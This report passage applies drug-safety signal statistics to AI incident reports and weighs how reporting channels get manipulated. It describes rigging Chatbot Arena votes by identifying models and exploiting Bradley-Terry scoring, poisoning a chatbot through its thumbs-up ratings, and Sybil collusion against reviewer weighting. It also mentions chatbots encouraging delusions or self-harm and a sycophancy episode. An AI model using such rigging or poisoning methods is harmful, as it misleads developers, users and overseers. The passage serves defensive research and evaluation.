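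Under-reporting does not distort the ratio if it is the same for every model. If 5% of users who experience a delusion report it whichever model they use, and reporting rates for other problems don't vary by model either, the missing 95% cancel out. The ratio can be distorted when reporting rates differ between models. Suppose delusions are no more common with model A than with its rivals, so its 1,000 or so reports would normally include 6 about delusions. If a television program about model A then raises the share of affected users who report from 5% to 25%, the 6 reports become 30, and the PRR rises to almost 5.

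Drug-safety specialists call this stimulated reporting. In 2007, the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine, changed the inactive ingredients in the tablets it sold in New Zealand. Eltroxin had attracted 14 reports of side effects in the previous 30 years. In the next 18 months, amid heavy press coverage, it attracted more than 1,400, although testing found the new tablets equivalent to the old ones. Publicity probably explains much of the increase, though some patients may have had real trouble with the switch.

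Reports can also prompt news stories. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI Incident Database blog post that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian described the post in a headline as a study finding fraud on an industrial scale. Readers of that headline might well have reported deepfakes they would otherwise have ignored. Analysts can reduce the problem by separately analyzing reports filed before the first major story, though there are often very few.

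### A signal that held up and one that did not

RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, went on sale in the United States in 1998. By July 1999, the national reporting system for vaccines had received 15 reports of infants with intussusception, a dangerous condition in which one part of the bowel slides into another. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended that doctors stop using the vaccine while it investigated. Researchers compared infants with and without the condition and found that the risk was more than 20 times as high as usual between 3 and 14 days after the first dose. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

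The other signal concerned semaglutide and liraglutide, which treat diabetes and obesity. In July 2023, the FDA began an inquiry after receiving reports of suicidal thoughts and behavior in people taking drugs of this type. The versions sold for weight loss already carried a warning, but it was based on older weight-loss drugs. *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* later found 94 reports of suicidal ideation with semaglutide and an ROR of 1.45, with a 95% interval of 1.18 to 1.77. It found no signal for liraglutide, which had an ROR of 1.04.

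Other analyses gave very different results.

| Data | Comparison | ROR |
|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization | Semaglutide against all other drugs, suicidal ideation | 1.45 |
| Europe | Semaglutide against dulaglutide, suicidal events | 2.05 |
| Europe | Semaglutide against liraglutide, suicidal events | 0.51 |
| FDA | Liraglutide, suicidal ideation | 3.26 |

The two European figures come from *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Suicidal Ideation*. Semaglutide looks twice as bad as one related drug and half as bad as another, so a headline could present it as either better or worse than related drugs. *Association of Glucagon‐Like Peptide‐1 Receptor Agonists and Suicidality*, which cites the FDA figure, also describes a randomized trial in which 1.0% of people taking liraglutide and 1.0% of those not taking it reported suicidal ideation.

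The results for completed suicide were even less stable. The ROR for liraglutide was 0.18 in the World Health Organization's data. *Comparative pharmacovigilance analysis of suicidality-related adverse events* reports an ROR of 18.1 in the FDA's data and attributes it to a very small number of cases. Neither number is a believable measure of risk. A ratio far below 1 may only mean that people taking a weight-loss drug send in many reports of nausea.

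The FDA settled the question with other evidence. It pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials covering 107,910 patients and found no increased risk of suicidal thoughts or behavior. It also used insurance claims from 2.2 million people with diabetes to compare those who had started one of these drugs with those who had started a different type of diabetes drug, and found no increase in intentional self-harm. In January 2026, it asked manufacturers to remove the warning from the three weight-loss products that carried it (FDA, 2026).

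The inquiry was still worthwhile, since 15 reports about RotaShield had looked no more conclusive at first. But it took two and a half years and depended on control groups and records of who had taken which drug. Outsiders studying chatbots have no control groups or comparable records of use.

### Estimates of use for AI systems

No published study appears to have calculated a PRR or ROR for AI systems. In the closest work so far, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues tried to supply the missing denominator. They asked how often chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal ideation or self-harm when US users seek support for it. They searched two incident databases, then estimated how many such conversations take place and how many include a bad response.

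| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries, AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Matching entries, OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Individual cases left in the OECD's entries | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Estimated conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |

The number of OECD entries rose almost tenfold, but most of that increase disappears once duplicates and general articles about chatbots are removed. The estimates suggest that bad responses did become more numerous, but that their share of these conversations fell from about 60% to about 33%.

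The estimated direction of change is more trustworthy than the totals. Mengesha and colleagues took OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of its weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and applied it to every chatbot. They did the same with OpenAI's figures for bad responses, but OpenAI had measured those on "challenging" conversations, so the estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million are probably too high. After allowing for rough uncertainty in their inputs, they gave a 59% probability that the rate of harm had fallen while use grew, and a 10% probability that both had risen. The data were inconclusive in the remaining 32% of cases.

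Self-driving cars allow a better comparison, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision and the number of miles driven. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly counts of these collision reports and of news-based entries in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The correlation was only 0.12, and they found no significant correlation when they allowed for delays of up to six months.

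Part of this mismatch may arise because the database included Teslas under human supervision and some crashes outside California. The database also never recorded more than four incidents in a month, and counts that small vary a lot by chance. Even so, the result counts against reading trends from press coverage. Abraham and colleagues also found that incidents per million miles fell while the raw count stayed flat, though the fall could be due to chance (*p* = 0.27).

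Few other AI systems have a usage record comparable to mileage. For deepfakes, the same researchers estimated use from the number of stars developers had given eight open-source projects on GitHub, and adjusted for publicity with Google search trends. Stars measure developers' interest in a tool, which may be only weakly related to how many people use it to deceive someone.

### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

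The FTC's complaint database, Consumer Sentinel, is the closest thing the United States has to a drug-safety reporting system for chatbots. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* found about 200 complaints in the database about major AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The FTC does not respond to each one, but a spokesperson said the agency uses complaints to decide where to direct its investigators and to inform consumers about fraud trends. The FDA uses signals in much the same way.

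Gizmodo requested a year of complaints about ChatGPT from the FTC and received 93, at a time when OpenAI claimed about 700 million weekly users. Mengesha and colleagues put the US share of ChatGPT's users at about 18%, which would mean one complaint for every 1.4 million weekly users in the country. If 0.15% of all weekly users show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, that would be about a million people a week. Most of those conversations may have gone well, but the comparison shows how little of what happens on ChatGPT could reach the FTC.

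Too few complaints arrive to support comparisons between companies. Suppose 5 of the 93 complaints about ChatGPT concerned encouraged delusions, compared with 1 of 30 about a competitor. The PRR would be 1.6, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 13, so ChatGPT could be far better or far worse than the competitor.

Many of the complaints also have nothing to do with how a model behaves. People wrote about subscriptions they could not cancel, and some complained about cryptocurrency services they had confused with xAI. FedScoop's *Responsive Complaints* (2025), a set of the original texts, includes one from the victim of a job scam involving hotel reviews, which used a website with "openai" in its address. An analyst who did not remove such complaints would wrongly count them against OpenAI.

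Other complaints are hard to classify. One complainant accused OpenAI of stealing ideas and offered as proof that three versions of ChatGPT had "independently confirmed the theft". A chatbot has no access to information about such a theft, so its agreement isn't evidence that one occurred. But if the accusation is false, the complaint may be good evidence that three versions of ChatGPT encouraged a false belief. An analyst who filed it under intellectual property would leave it out of the count for delusions. The FTC's own labels don't help much, since "Other-Other Update" appears on complaints about a deleted account, exposed conversations and the removal of older models.

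Social media supplies many more complaints. *Understanding the Relationship Between Firms' AI Technology Innovation and Consumer Complaints* (2026) collected 176,167 posts from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit during 2023 and used software to separate complaints from other posts by topic. That is enough posts for stable ratios, and the total is a rough denominator, though it measures how much people talk about ChatGPT, not how much they use it.

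### How well the method transfers to AI

A drug usually keeps the same active ingredient for decades, while a chatbot can change several times a year under one name. Suppose model A had ten versions with 100 reports each. If the 30 delusion reports were spread evenly, each version would have 3 and a PRR of 5, with an interval from about 1.6 to 16. If all 30 concerned one version, that version's PRR would be 50, and the combined figure would not show that the other nine had no such reports. Analysts can't tell these cases apart without knowing the version, which is often missing from reports.

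People also use several chatbots, sometimes on the same day about the same worry. Someone who spent a month discussing a conspiracy with three chatbots may complain only about the last one or the most famous. Drug reports have a similar problem, since patients often take several drugs and reports frequently fail to list them all, but drug-safety analysts can at least look for combinations that appear together unusually often.

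Inconsistent definitions can also distort the comparison. Doctors broadly agree on what a heart attack is, but one reader may call a conversation an encouraged delusion while another calls it sycophancy or role-play. If coders moved half of model A's 30 reports into a category for sycophancy and left the other models' reports alone, the PRR would fall from 5 to 2.5. Coders would be less likely to introduce such a bias if they didn't know which model each report concerned.

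The developer of model A could avoid much of this trouble by searching its own conversations and calculating a rate, as Sharma and colleagues did with Claude. Disproportionality analysis is therefore most useful to outsiders, or to a developer that doesn't yet know what to search for. It would be even more useful if developers published monthly conversation counts for each version, much as California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report their mileage.

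Regulators can sometimes demand such figures. In October 2026, the FTC subpoenaed both leading US developers, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas concerned safety incidents, so they are not evidence that the FTC was acting on a count of consumer complaints.

Once a signal appears, though, AI faults are often easier to check than drug side effects. A tester can send the same thousand prompts to model A and its competitors in an afternoon, whereas nobody can ethically give a suspect drug to thousands of people to see who becomes suicidal. If model A fails far more often, the tester has direct evidence of a flaw and no longer needs the ratio. For harms that develop over weeks of conversation, a developer could compare users who received different versions in an A/B test, the nearest equivalent to the trials that cleared semaglutide.

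## The view that any influential reporting channel will be manipulated

Counting reports gives people a reason to fake them. Suppose 6 of model A's 1,000 complaints concern delusions, the same share as for its rivals. A competitor then files 24 invented ones, which one person could write in an afternoon. The proportional reporting ratio rises from 1 to 4.9, with a 95% interval from 3.2 to 7.5. Thirty genuine complaints would have produced almost the same signal.

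Hiding a real signal takes more work, but it doesn't require false reports. Even if model A's 30 delusion complaints are genuine, its maker could lower the PRR from 5 to 1 by encouraging 4,000 customers to complain about a price increase.

Pessimists expect people to manipulate reports wherever those reports affect rankings, payments, reputations or regulation, because someone then gains by supplying false ones. A feedback form that no one reads gives no one a reason to manipulate it, but it is also useless. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued more generally in the 1970s that the more people rely on a statistic to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it.

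Manipulation is worthwhile when *q* × *G* is greater than *n* × *K* + *F*, where *q* is the chance of success, *G* the manipulator's gain from success, *n* the number of false reports needed, *K* the cost of each, and *F* the expected penalty. *G* rises as a channel becomes more influential. Language models have made *K* very small, and *F* is often close to zero because a banned reporter can open a new account.

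So someone will probably try to manipulate the channel. Whether that makes it useless depends largely on how long it takes to reject a false report. Suppose a company receives 100 reports, half of them right, and someone adds 900 invented ones that look just as good. The chance that any given report is right falls from 50% to 5%, which is still ten times the 0.5% threshold for investigating the pharmacy dosing complaint. But if each report takes an engineer two days to check, the work grows from 200 days to 2,000, or about a year's work for eight engineers, and most teams would stop reading the reports long before they finished.

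### Motives and methods

Money is an obvious motive for manipulation where a program pays for reports. A shop may also stand to profit from getting a competitor's pages removed from search results. Governments and their supporters use false reports to silence critics. Other people have a grievance, often a justified one, and want to punish the company. Some do it for amusement. In 2016, users of message boards such as 4chan goaded Microsoft's chatbot Tay into racist remarks, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Many of the screenshots were genuine, even though users had set out to provoke the remarks.

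People with any of these motives can choose among several methods. The examples below all concern the pharmacy chatbot and are invented.

| Method | Example | Are the reports true? |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A rival's employee forges a screenshot of a dangerous dose | No |
| Selective truth | A rival tests 5,000 questions and publishes the 12 worst answers without saying how many it tried | Yes |
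| Repetition | One customer files the same real complaint 40 times in different words | Yes, but 39 are duplicates |
| Coordination | A campaign asks 500 supporters to report an answer that most of them never saw | One may be |
| Flooding | Someone submits 10,000 machine-written reports so that staff cannot find the real ones | Few or none |

An investigator who checked each report separately could catch the forged screenshot but would confirm that all 12 answers the rival chose are real. They mislead only because readers don't know about the other 4,988.

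### Machine-written bug reports

Bug bounties show how incentives change when reports are cheap to write. Suppose a program pays $500 for a valid report, a language model can write a report for 20 cents, and one in a thousand of these reports is valid. Someone who submits 1,000 reports spends $200 and earns $500. If each report takes 15 minutes to check, the maintainers spend 250 hours to learn about one vulnerability. The reporter can profit without lying, just by not checking whether the reports are true.

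The best-known case is curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. According to LWN, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried several remedies before ending the project's bug bounty. A new form required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Bans failed because reporters could return the next day under new names. Public shaming reduced the problem but didn't end it.

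The curl project stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's new policy, which says that bounties give people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

Google's Chrome team kept accepting machine-written reports but told its staff to spend less time on them. Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports* lists warning signs, including functions that do not exist, irrelevant references to known vulnerabilities, and one person filing dozens of reports in a day. It tells staff to skip the prose and look for code that could plausibly demonstrate the bug, or for a believable record of a crash. If a report has neither, they may close it "out of hand". Under the guidance, using AI does not automatically make a report invalid.

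Then the reports improved. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that curl had returned to the HackerOne platform in March and was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025. Almost all of them showed signs of AI use, but 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, which matched or exceeded the 2024 rate. More of the others described ordinary bugs. By May the project was getting more than one report a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Simon Willison quoted on his link blog for May 26, 2026.

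When someone asked what curl had done to cause this, Stenberg replied that "the tooling changed" and curl had not. That probably explains most of the change, but curl had also stopped paying for reports only weeks earlier, which may have driven away people who submitted them on the slim chance of being paid. People from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend, which supports his explanation. However, he calls this poll unscientific, and the projects that answered may not be typical.

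Programs that pay for reports have had a worse year. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd, which runs a program for OpenAI, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and that most were false or of low quality. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, recalls that Google warned about hallucinated bugs the same month. On October 1, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bounty program, which paid between $100 and $31,337 per report. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, quotes Google's explanation that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid. Google expects to announce plans for a new version of the program in early 2027. Its separate bounty for AI products stayed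 open.

Google pays for reports and curl does not, but the difference in their results may not show that payment attracts bad reports. The difference may be smaller than it looks. Curl confirms 15–16% of the reports it receives, so about 85% do not describe a vulnerability, which could also be called a vast majority. Google published no rate to compare. The two programs also cover different software and may attract different reporters.

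Good reports can overwhelm a team too, so the pessimists' worry about capacity doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. At one report a day and a 15% confirmation rate, curl would have to fix about 55 vulnerabilities a year and reject or reclassify about 310 other reports. In the May post, Stenberg described unprecedented pressure on the security team and said his wife had raised concerns about his hours. The Internet Bug Bounty, a program for open-source software, paused new reports because of an influx of AI-assisted research, according to SecurityWeek.

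Reports of AI behavior may be harder to screen than reports of software bugs. A Chrome engineer can search the code and find that a function named in a report does not exist. Someone without the provider's logs has no similarly easy way to find that a chatbot conversation was invented.

### Mass reporting and false copyright notices

Social media platforms have dealt with organized false reports for longer than AI developers have. In December 2021, Meta said it had removed a network in Vietnam that was trying to get critics of the government thrown off Facebook. Its members had filed hundreds of complaints against some targets and thousands against others. Many also ran fake accounts in their targets' names, then reported the real accounts as impostors. This was politically motivated brigading against people who had not broken Facebook's rules.

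Review bombing, in which many people give a product bad reviews within a short time, is harder to judge. When the trading app Robinhood restricted purchases of GameStop shares in January 2021, angry users pushed its rating on Google's app store down to about one star. Google deleted roughly 100,000 reviews. Some reviewers had probably never used Robinhood, but many customers had a legitimate complaint. The timing and number of the reviews showed that people were responding to the same event, but a product that had just failed everyone at once would produce the same pattern.

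False copyright notices are the clearest example of businesses using a complaint system against competitors. Under US law, a platform can protect itself from liability by promptly removing material that a copyright notice identifies, which encourages it to remove the material before checking whether the notice is valid. In November 2023, Google sued two men it believed to be in Vietnam, alleging that they had opened at least 65 accounts and used them to file thousands of fraudulent notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, many of them belonging to rival sellers of printed T-shirts. Security researchers use the term "Sybil accounts" for multiple accounts that one party controls and presents as separate people.

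These figures are allegations from a company's lawsuit, but they suggest how much a few people can do when a complaint takes effect before anyone checks it. A false report to an AI developer normally doesn't take effect automatically, but it would if, for example, a regulator suspended any chatbot that received 50 complaints in a week.

Social media posts about AI also serve as evidence, since researchers collect them and developers watch them. The OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026) describes marketing firms that flooded Reddit, particularly a forum about biohacking, with promotional and fake posts to influence what chatbots recommend. These posts advertised products rather than complaining about chatbots, but firms can fake complaints in the same way, and anyone who counts complaints on Reddit should allow for this.

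### Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

The most detailed research on manipulation in AI is about votes. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking that developers advertise and customers consult. People also bet on it. Struct lists one betting market about Meta that the leaderboard would settle and another, with $1.81 million in trades, on whether Anthropic would have the best model at the end of June 2026. These uses give people a motive to rig the ranking, but they are not evidence that anyone has.

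A manipulator first has to work out which model wrote each answer, and this is easy to do. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the words that models used in response to chosen prompts. The classifiers recognized a target model more than 95% of the time. The researchers then simulated attacks using records of about 1.7 million real votes.

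| Target model | Change in rank | Votes needed | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs many more prompts than votes because the site picks models more or less at random, so the target rarely appears. If the site had no defenses, the attacker's main expense would be about $440 to build the classifier. If the site ignored repeated prompts, each new prompt would cost the attacker about $2.20 in extra training, or roughly $450,000 for the move from fifth place to first. Huang and colleagues worked with the site on defenses, some of which it already had, such as bot detection. At the time, the site's operators knew of no attempts to rig the ranking.

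*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid wasting most of the prompts. The site uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a score and assumes that a model with score *a* beats one with score *b* with probability *e*^*a* / (*e*^*a* + *e*^*b*). The site chooses the scores that best fit all the votes, so a vote between two models also affects the position of others. Suppose a manipulator wants to promote model A, and model B is just ahead of it. The manipulator can vote for a weak model over B, which lowers B's score, and A may overtake B even though A wasn't in that contest.

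In an idealized simulation with 20,000 rigged votes, this method raised target models by about 10 places on average, while voting only when the target appeared raised them by about 4. In a smaller, more realistic test, with 25 models whose identities the attacker had to guess, the average gain was 3 to 5 places.

Min and colleagues also tested defenses. Suspending users who kept giving the same response removed about 80% of the gain from one simple attack. Another defense flagged users whose votes differed from normal patterns, but when attackers cast about 20% of their votes normally, the detection rate fell to 20% and the attackers lost less than 15% of their gain. A third defense discarded votes for unlikely winners, but the better attacks still raised a model by more than six places.

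A manipulator may not have to vote dishonestly. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested what they call strategic prompting, where the manipulator writes prompts that the favored model answers well and then votes sincerely for the better answer. In a set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models, adding contests in Hungarian moved Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th. As few as 500 added prompts could change some ranks. This is selective truth, since every vote is honest but the ranking still misleads anyone who doesn't ask questions in Hungarian.

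Fleisig and colleagues also added copies of models that usually lost to the favored model but usually beat its competitors. Combined with strategic prompting, this raised one model by 45 places, though only nine models rose by more than ten. With copies alone, a change to the scoring formula cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly.

Careless voters can also distort the ranking. A visitor who votes at random to see which models wrote the answers may not intend to affect it. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) summarizes an earlier study in which making 10% of votes malicious or low-quality moved a model by up to five places.

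All of this research used simulations or old votes. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of manipulated votes needed to change a ranking grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. In their data, gaining two or three places took up to 2,000 votes. The site's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so the same gain there might take up to 100,000.

The figures also don't apply to behavior reports, because a report makes a claim about what a system did, which someone can check against logs or by rerunning the prompt. A vote records a preference, and nobody can show that the voter didn't really hold it. Someone also usually reads a report before acting on it, whereas a leaderboard adds up votes automatically. Reports become much more like votes when an analyst counts them without verifying them and compares the totals.

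### Poisoning a model through its feedback buttons

Developers sometimes train models on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as OpenAI did before the sycophancy episode. The users who gave those ratings were not trying to sabotage ChatGPT, but *FDI* (2024), a study of attacks on code-generation systems, had already shown that malicious users could exploit the feedback channel of such a system.

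In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary user could do the same to a chatbot. The simulated attacker could write prompts and rate answers but not edit them, so it used prompts that sometimes led the model to give a false answer and rated those answers favorably. The researchers then trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on a mix of these ratings and normal feedback.

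With 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal as much as 65% of the time in a two-option test, up from 5%. Its general ability barely changed, so a developer who looked only at standard test scores would have missed the problem. Adding normal feedback did little to dilute the attack. In a test with false financial news, about 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 normal ones raised the model's rate of choosing the false answer from 34% to 73%.

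The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. At the usual doses, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the financial news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, only 16% of its answers were false. Code was an exception. After training on 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote an insecure connection setting in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to shift a model toward something it can already do than to teach it a new fact.

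With a different training method, the effect was only about 11% in the two-option test and 5% in open answers. The researchers did not test a commercial developer's training process, which may filter suspicious ratings or give them little influence. The study is good evidence that a developer should not train directly on raw ratings from strangers, but it provides little evidence about written complaints, which an engineer can investigate without training a model on them.

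### False reports from rivals

AI companies have strong reasons to want their competitors to look unsafe, but there seems to be no well-documented public case of an AI company, or someone working for one, planting false reports about the behavior of a rival's AI. This is only slightly reassuring, because a competent agent would use ordinary-looking accounts, and the target often couldn't tell the agent from an angry customer.

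The nearest documented case is a foreign influence operation. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a China-origin group that used ChatGPT to write comments and make images criticizing US tariffs. OpenAI linked the group to a network of probably fake accounts that also seemed to be spreading claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. It called these claims "entirely false" and found that most of the posts attracted little or no engagement and that no genuine account with a large audience had repeated the claims.

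OpenAI is an interested party, although it could see what the operators typed into ChatGPT. The allegation was about a data breach, not a model's behavior, and OpenAI did not attribute it to a competing company. But the case shows that someone has tried to spread false claims about an AI developer through accounts made to look like those of ordinary people.

Stokel-Walker's *Companies are getting AI chatbots to smear their competitors* describes firms outside the AI industry that try to get chatbots to disparage competing products. This suggests that some businesses would be willing to plant false reports, but it is not evidence that any AI developer has done so.

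Rivals can do a lot of damage with true findings. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. Each had an interest in finding faults, but both had agreed to the tests and described their methods, so readers could judge the results. A company that secretly tested a competitor and released only the worst conversations would mislead readers by selection, even if every conversation were genuine.

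The New York Times and OpenAI have had a similar dispute in court. The Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and included 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing its articles nearly word for word. OpenAI responded that the Times had "paid someone to hack" its products and had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get the examples. The Times said it was only looking for evidence of copying. Even by OpenAI's account, the model produced the text. Needing that many attempts would matter a great deal to an estimate of how often ordinary users see copied articles, but much less to whether the model could reproduce them.

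Selection can also make a model look better than it is. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that one provider had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before making one public, which ranked second. Suppose all 27 were equally good and chance typically moved a score by 10 points. The highest-scoring variant would then score about 20 points too high on average, even though every vote was genuine. Similarly, someone who tries 27 ways to make a competitor's model fail and publishes only the worst result makes that model look worse than it is.

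### An excuse to dismiss real complaints

Critics of the pessimistic view worry that developers will use it as an excuse to ignore people with real complaints. A developer can call a sudden wave of reports a campaign, an embarrassing screenshot a fake, and a persistent tester a hacker. The developer often has the only records that could prove it wrong, and it saves money by not investigating.

Software maintainers have a better excuse than most for giving reports little attention, since many of them are volunteers. Early in the wave of machine-written bug reports, the security specialist Seth Larson advised them to treat low-quality reports as malicious and to put as little effort into answering them as the reporter had put into writing them. According to ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad*, he suggested replying that the report looks AI-generated,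 incorrect or spam and asking for more justification. That reply gives an honest reporter a chance to defend the report. A maintainer who followed the advice without sending it would miss any real bug the reporter had found.

When curl was ending its bounty, Stenberg already knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. If curl had responded to the junk reports of 2025 by banning all AI-assisted reports, and had managed to enforce the ban, it would have rejected nearly everything it received in the spring of 2026, including almost all the confirmed vulnerabilities.

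A similar ban on AI-written complaints about chatbots would be unfair to people who write poorly in English or have a disability that makes writing difficult. They may ask a chatbot to describe what happened to them, and the result could be long, full of emojis and padded with speculation about harm, which are all among Chromium's warning signs. Chrome's staff can reasonably ignore the padding because they look for a working demonstration. A safety team could also ignore it and ask for the conversation.

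The objection is weaker against a company that checks reports before dismissing them. Google was right that people had forged some AI Overviews, and it still fixed the real errors. Tencent checked its logs before it rejected the theory that a human had insulted Jianghan. Critics can fairly demand that a company also support any claim of a coordinated attack with evidence, such as accounts created on the same day, identical mistakes in supposedly separate reports, or logs with no trace of the reported conversations.

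Good evidence that complaints were coordinated does not show that they are false. Suppose a patients' group asks its 500 members to report the pharmacy chatbot because one of them says it recommended a dangerous dose. The pharmacy can count their submissions as a single report, but it still has to find out whether the chatbot gave that answer.

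## Whether screening and weighting can withstand coordinated reporting

Pessimists and drug-safety statisticians disagree about whether a team can remove or discount enough false reports to keep its counts useful. Model A's 30 delusion reports out of 1,000 gave it a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 5. A campaign that added 100 false delusion reports would raise the PRR to about 19.7, while the 4,000 price complaints described earlier would lower it to 1.

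Suppose the team has a fairly good screen, which rejects 90% of false reports but also 10% of genuine ones, whichever model they concern.

| Situation | Delusion reports about model A | PRR |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 30 of 1,000 | 5 |
| 100 false delusion reports added | 130 of 1,100 | 19.7 |
| The same, after screening | 37 of 910 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 false delusion reports added, after screening | 127 of 1,000 | 21.2 |
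| 4,000 genuine price complaints added | 30 of 5,000 | 1 |
| The same, after screening | 27 of 4,500 | 1 |

With the screen in place, 100 false reports do little harm, since a PRR of 6.8 would prompt the same inquiry as a PRR of 5. But a campaign that uses a language model can easily file 1,000. A screen that catches a fixed share of false reports therefore works only if something else limits how many reports one party can file.

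The screen can't remove the price complaints, because they are genuine. An analyst could leave out price complaints for all models, which would bring the PRR back to about 5 if few of the original reports concerned prices. Leaving out the campaign's complaints gets harder if they are spread over 50 subjects.

### Weighting reporters by their record

A team can also give some people's judgments more weight than others'. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) examines a weighting rule that Nitzan and Paroush published in 1982. If each person answers a yes-or-no question correctly with a known probability *q*, and their errors are independent, the best weight for each person's answer is ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), the logarithm of the odds that the person is right.

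Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of about 2.2, someone who is right 60% of the time gets about 0.41, and someone who guesses gets zero. One 90% person therefore counts for about as much as five 60% people. If the 90% person says that a fault is real and five 60% people say that it isn't, the fault is slightly more likely than not to be real, assuming the chances were even beforehand. If a sixth 60% person also says that it isn't, the fault is slightly less likely than not to be real.

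This rule works better for reviewers who all judge the same case than for people who file reports. People report a chatbot's insults, but hardly anyone files a report to say it was polite, so there are few "no" answers to weigh against the complaints.

The team also has to estimate *q*. If it has confirmed nine of someone's ten reports, the 95% interval for that person's true accuracy runs from about 60% to 98%, so their weight could be anywhere from 0.4 to 4. A perfect record would give infinite weight. A common fix is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record, so that ten out of ten becomes 11 out of 12 and the weight is 2.4. Someone with no record is then treated as one out of two and gets a weight of zero.

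A manipulator can build up a good record and then exploit it. After 20 accurate reports about wrong opening hours, a false report about a dangerous dose would have a weight of 3.0, as much as seven people who are right 60% of the time. Keeping separate records for trivial and serious reports would make this harder. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) studied a related attack, in which malicious crowd workers blended in with normal ones. They substantially increased the errors on the items they targeted, although two defenses reduced the damage.

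### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Often nobody knows which past judgments were right. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates people's accuracy from how well they agree. Applied to reviewers who decide whether screenshots are genuine, it works roughly like this:

1. Take the majority answer on each screenshot as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate how often each reviewer says "genuine" when the provisional answer is "genuine", and how often when it is "forged".
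3. Use these estimates to weight the reviewers and recalculate the probable answer for each screenshot.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Careless reviewers disagree with everyone else and lose influence. The method assumes, however, that reviewers make their mistakes independently, and colluding reviewers do not.

Suppose five reviewers judge 100 screenshots. Three are honest, and each is right 80% of the time. One skilled person controls the other two accounts and uses both to answer 90 cases correctly and give the same false answer on the ten that matter to them. A simple majority vote would get about five of those ten wrong, because the false answer wins whenever at least one honest reviewer is wrong.

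The weighting makes this worse. The two colluding accounts agree with the majority on about 94% of all 100 cases, and the honest reviewers on about 80%. In the next round, the colluders have a combined weight of 5.6 against 4.1 for the three honest reviewers, so the false answer wins all ten cases. (For simplicity, this calculation gives each reviewer a single accuracy.)

Later algorithms have the same weakness. *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (2026) analyzes four that weigh sources by estimated reliability. One has some protection against a single Sybil account but not against a coalition. In two others, each extra account keeps adding weight to the false answer.

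*Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) had more encouraging results. It added spammers or colluding workers to real datasets until they supplied half of all the labels, and its weighted vote was more robust than a simple majority vote. But the added workers answered every task, which may have made them easier to distinguish from ordinary workers.

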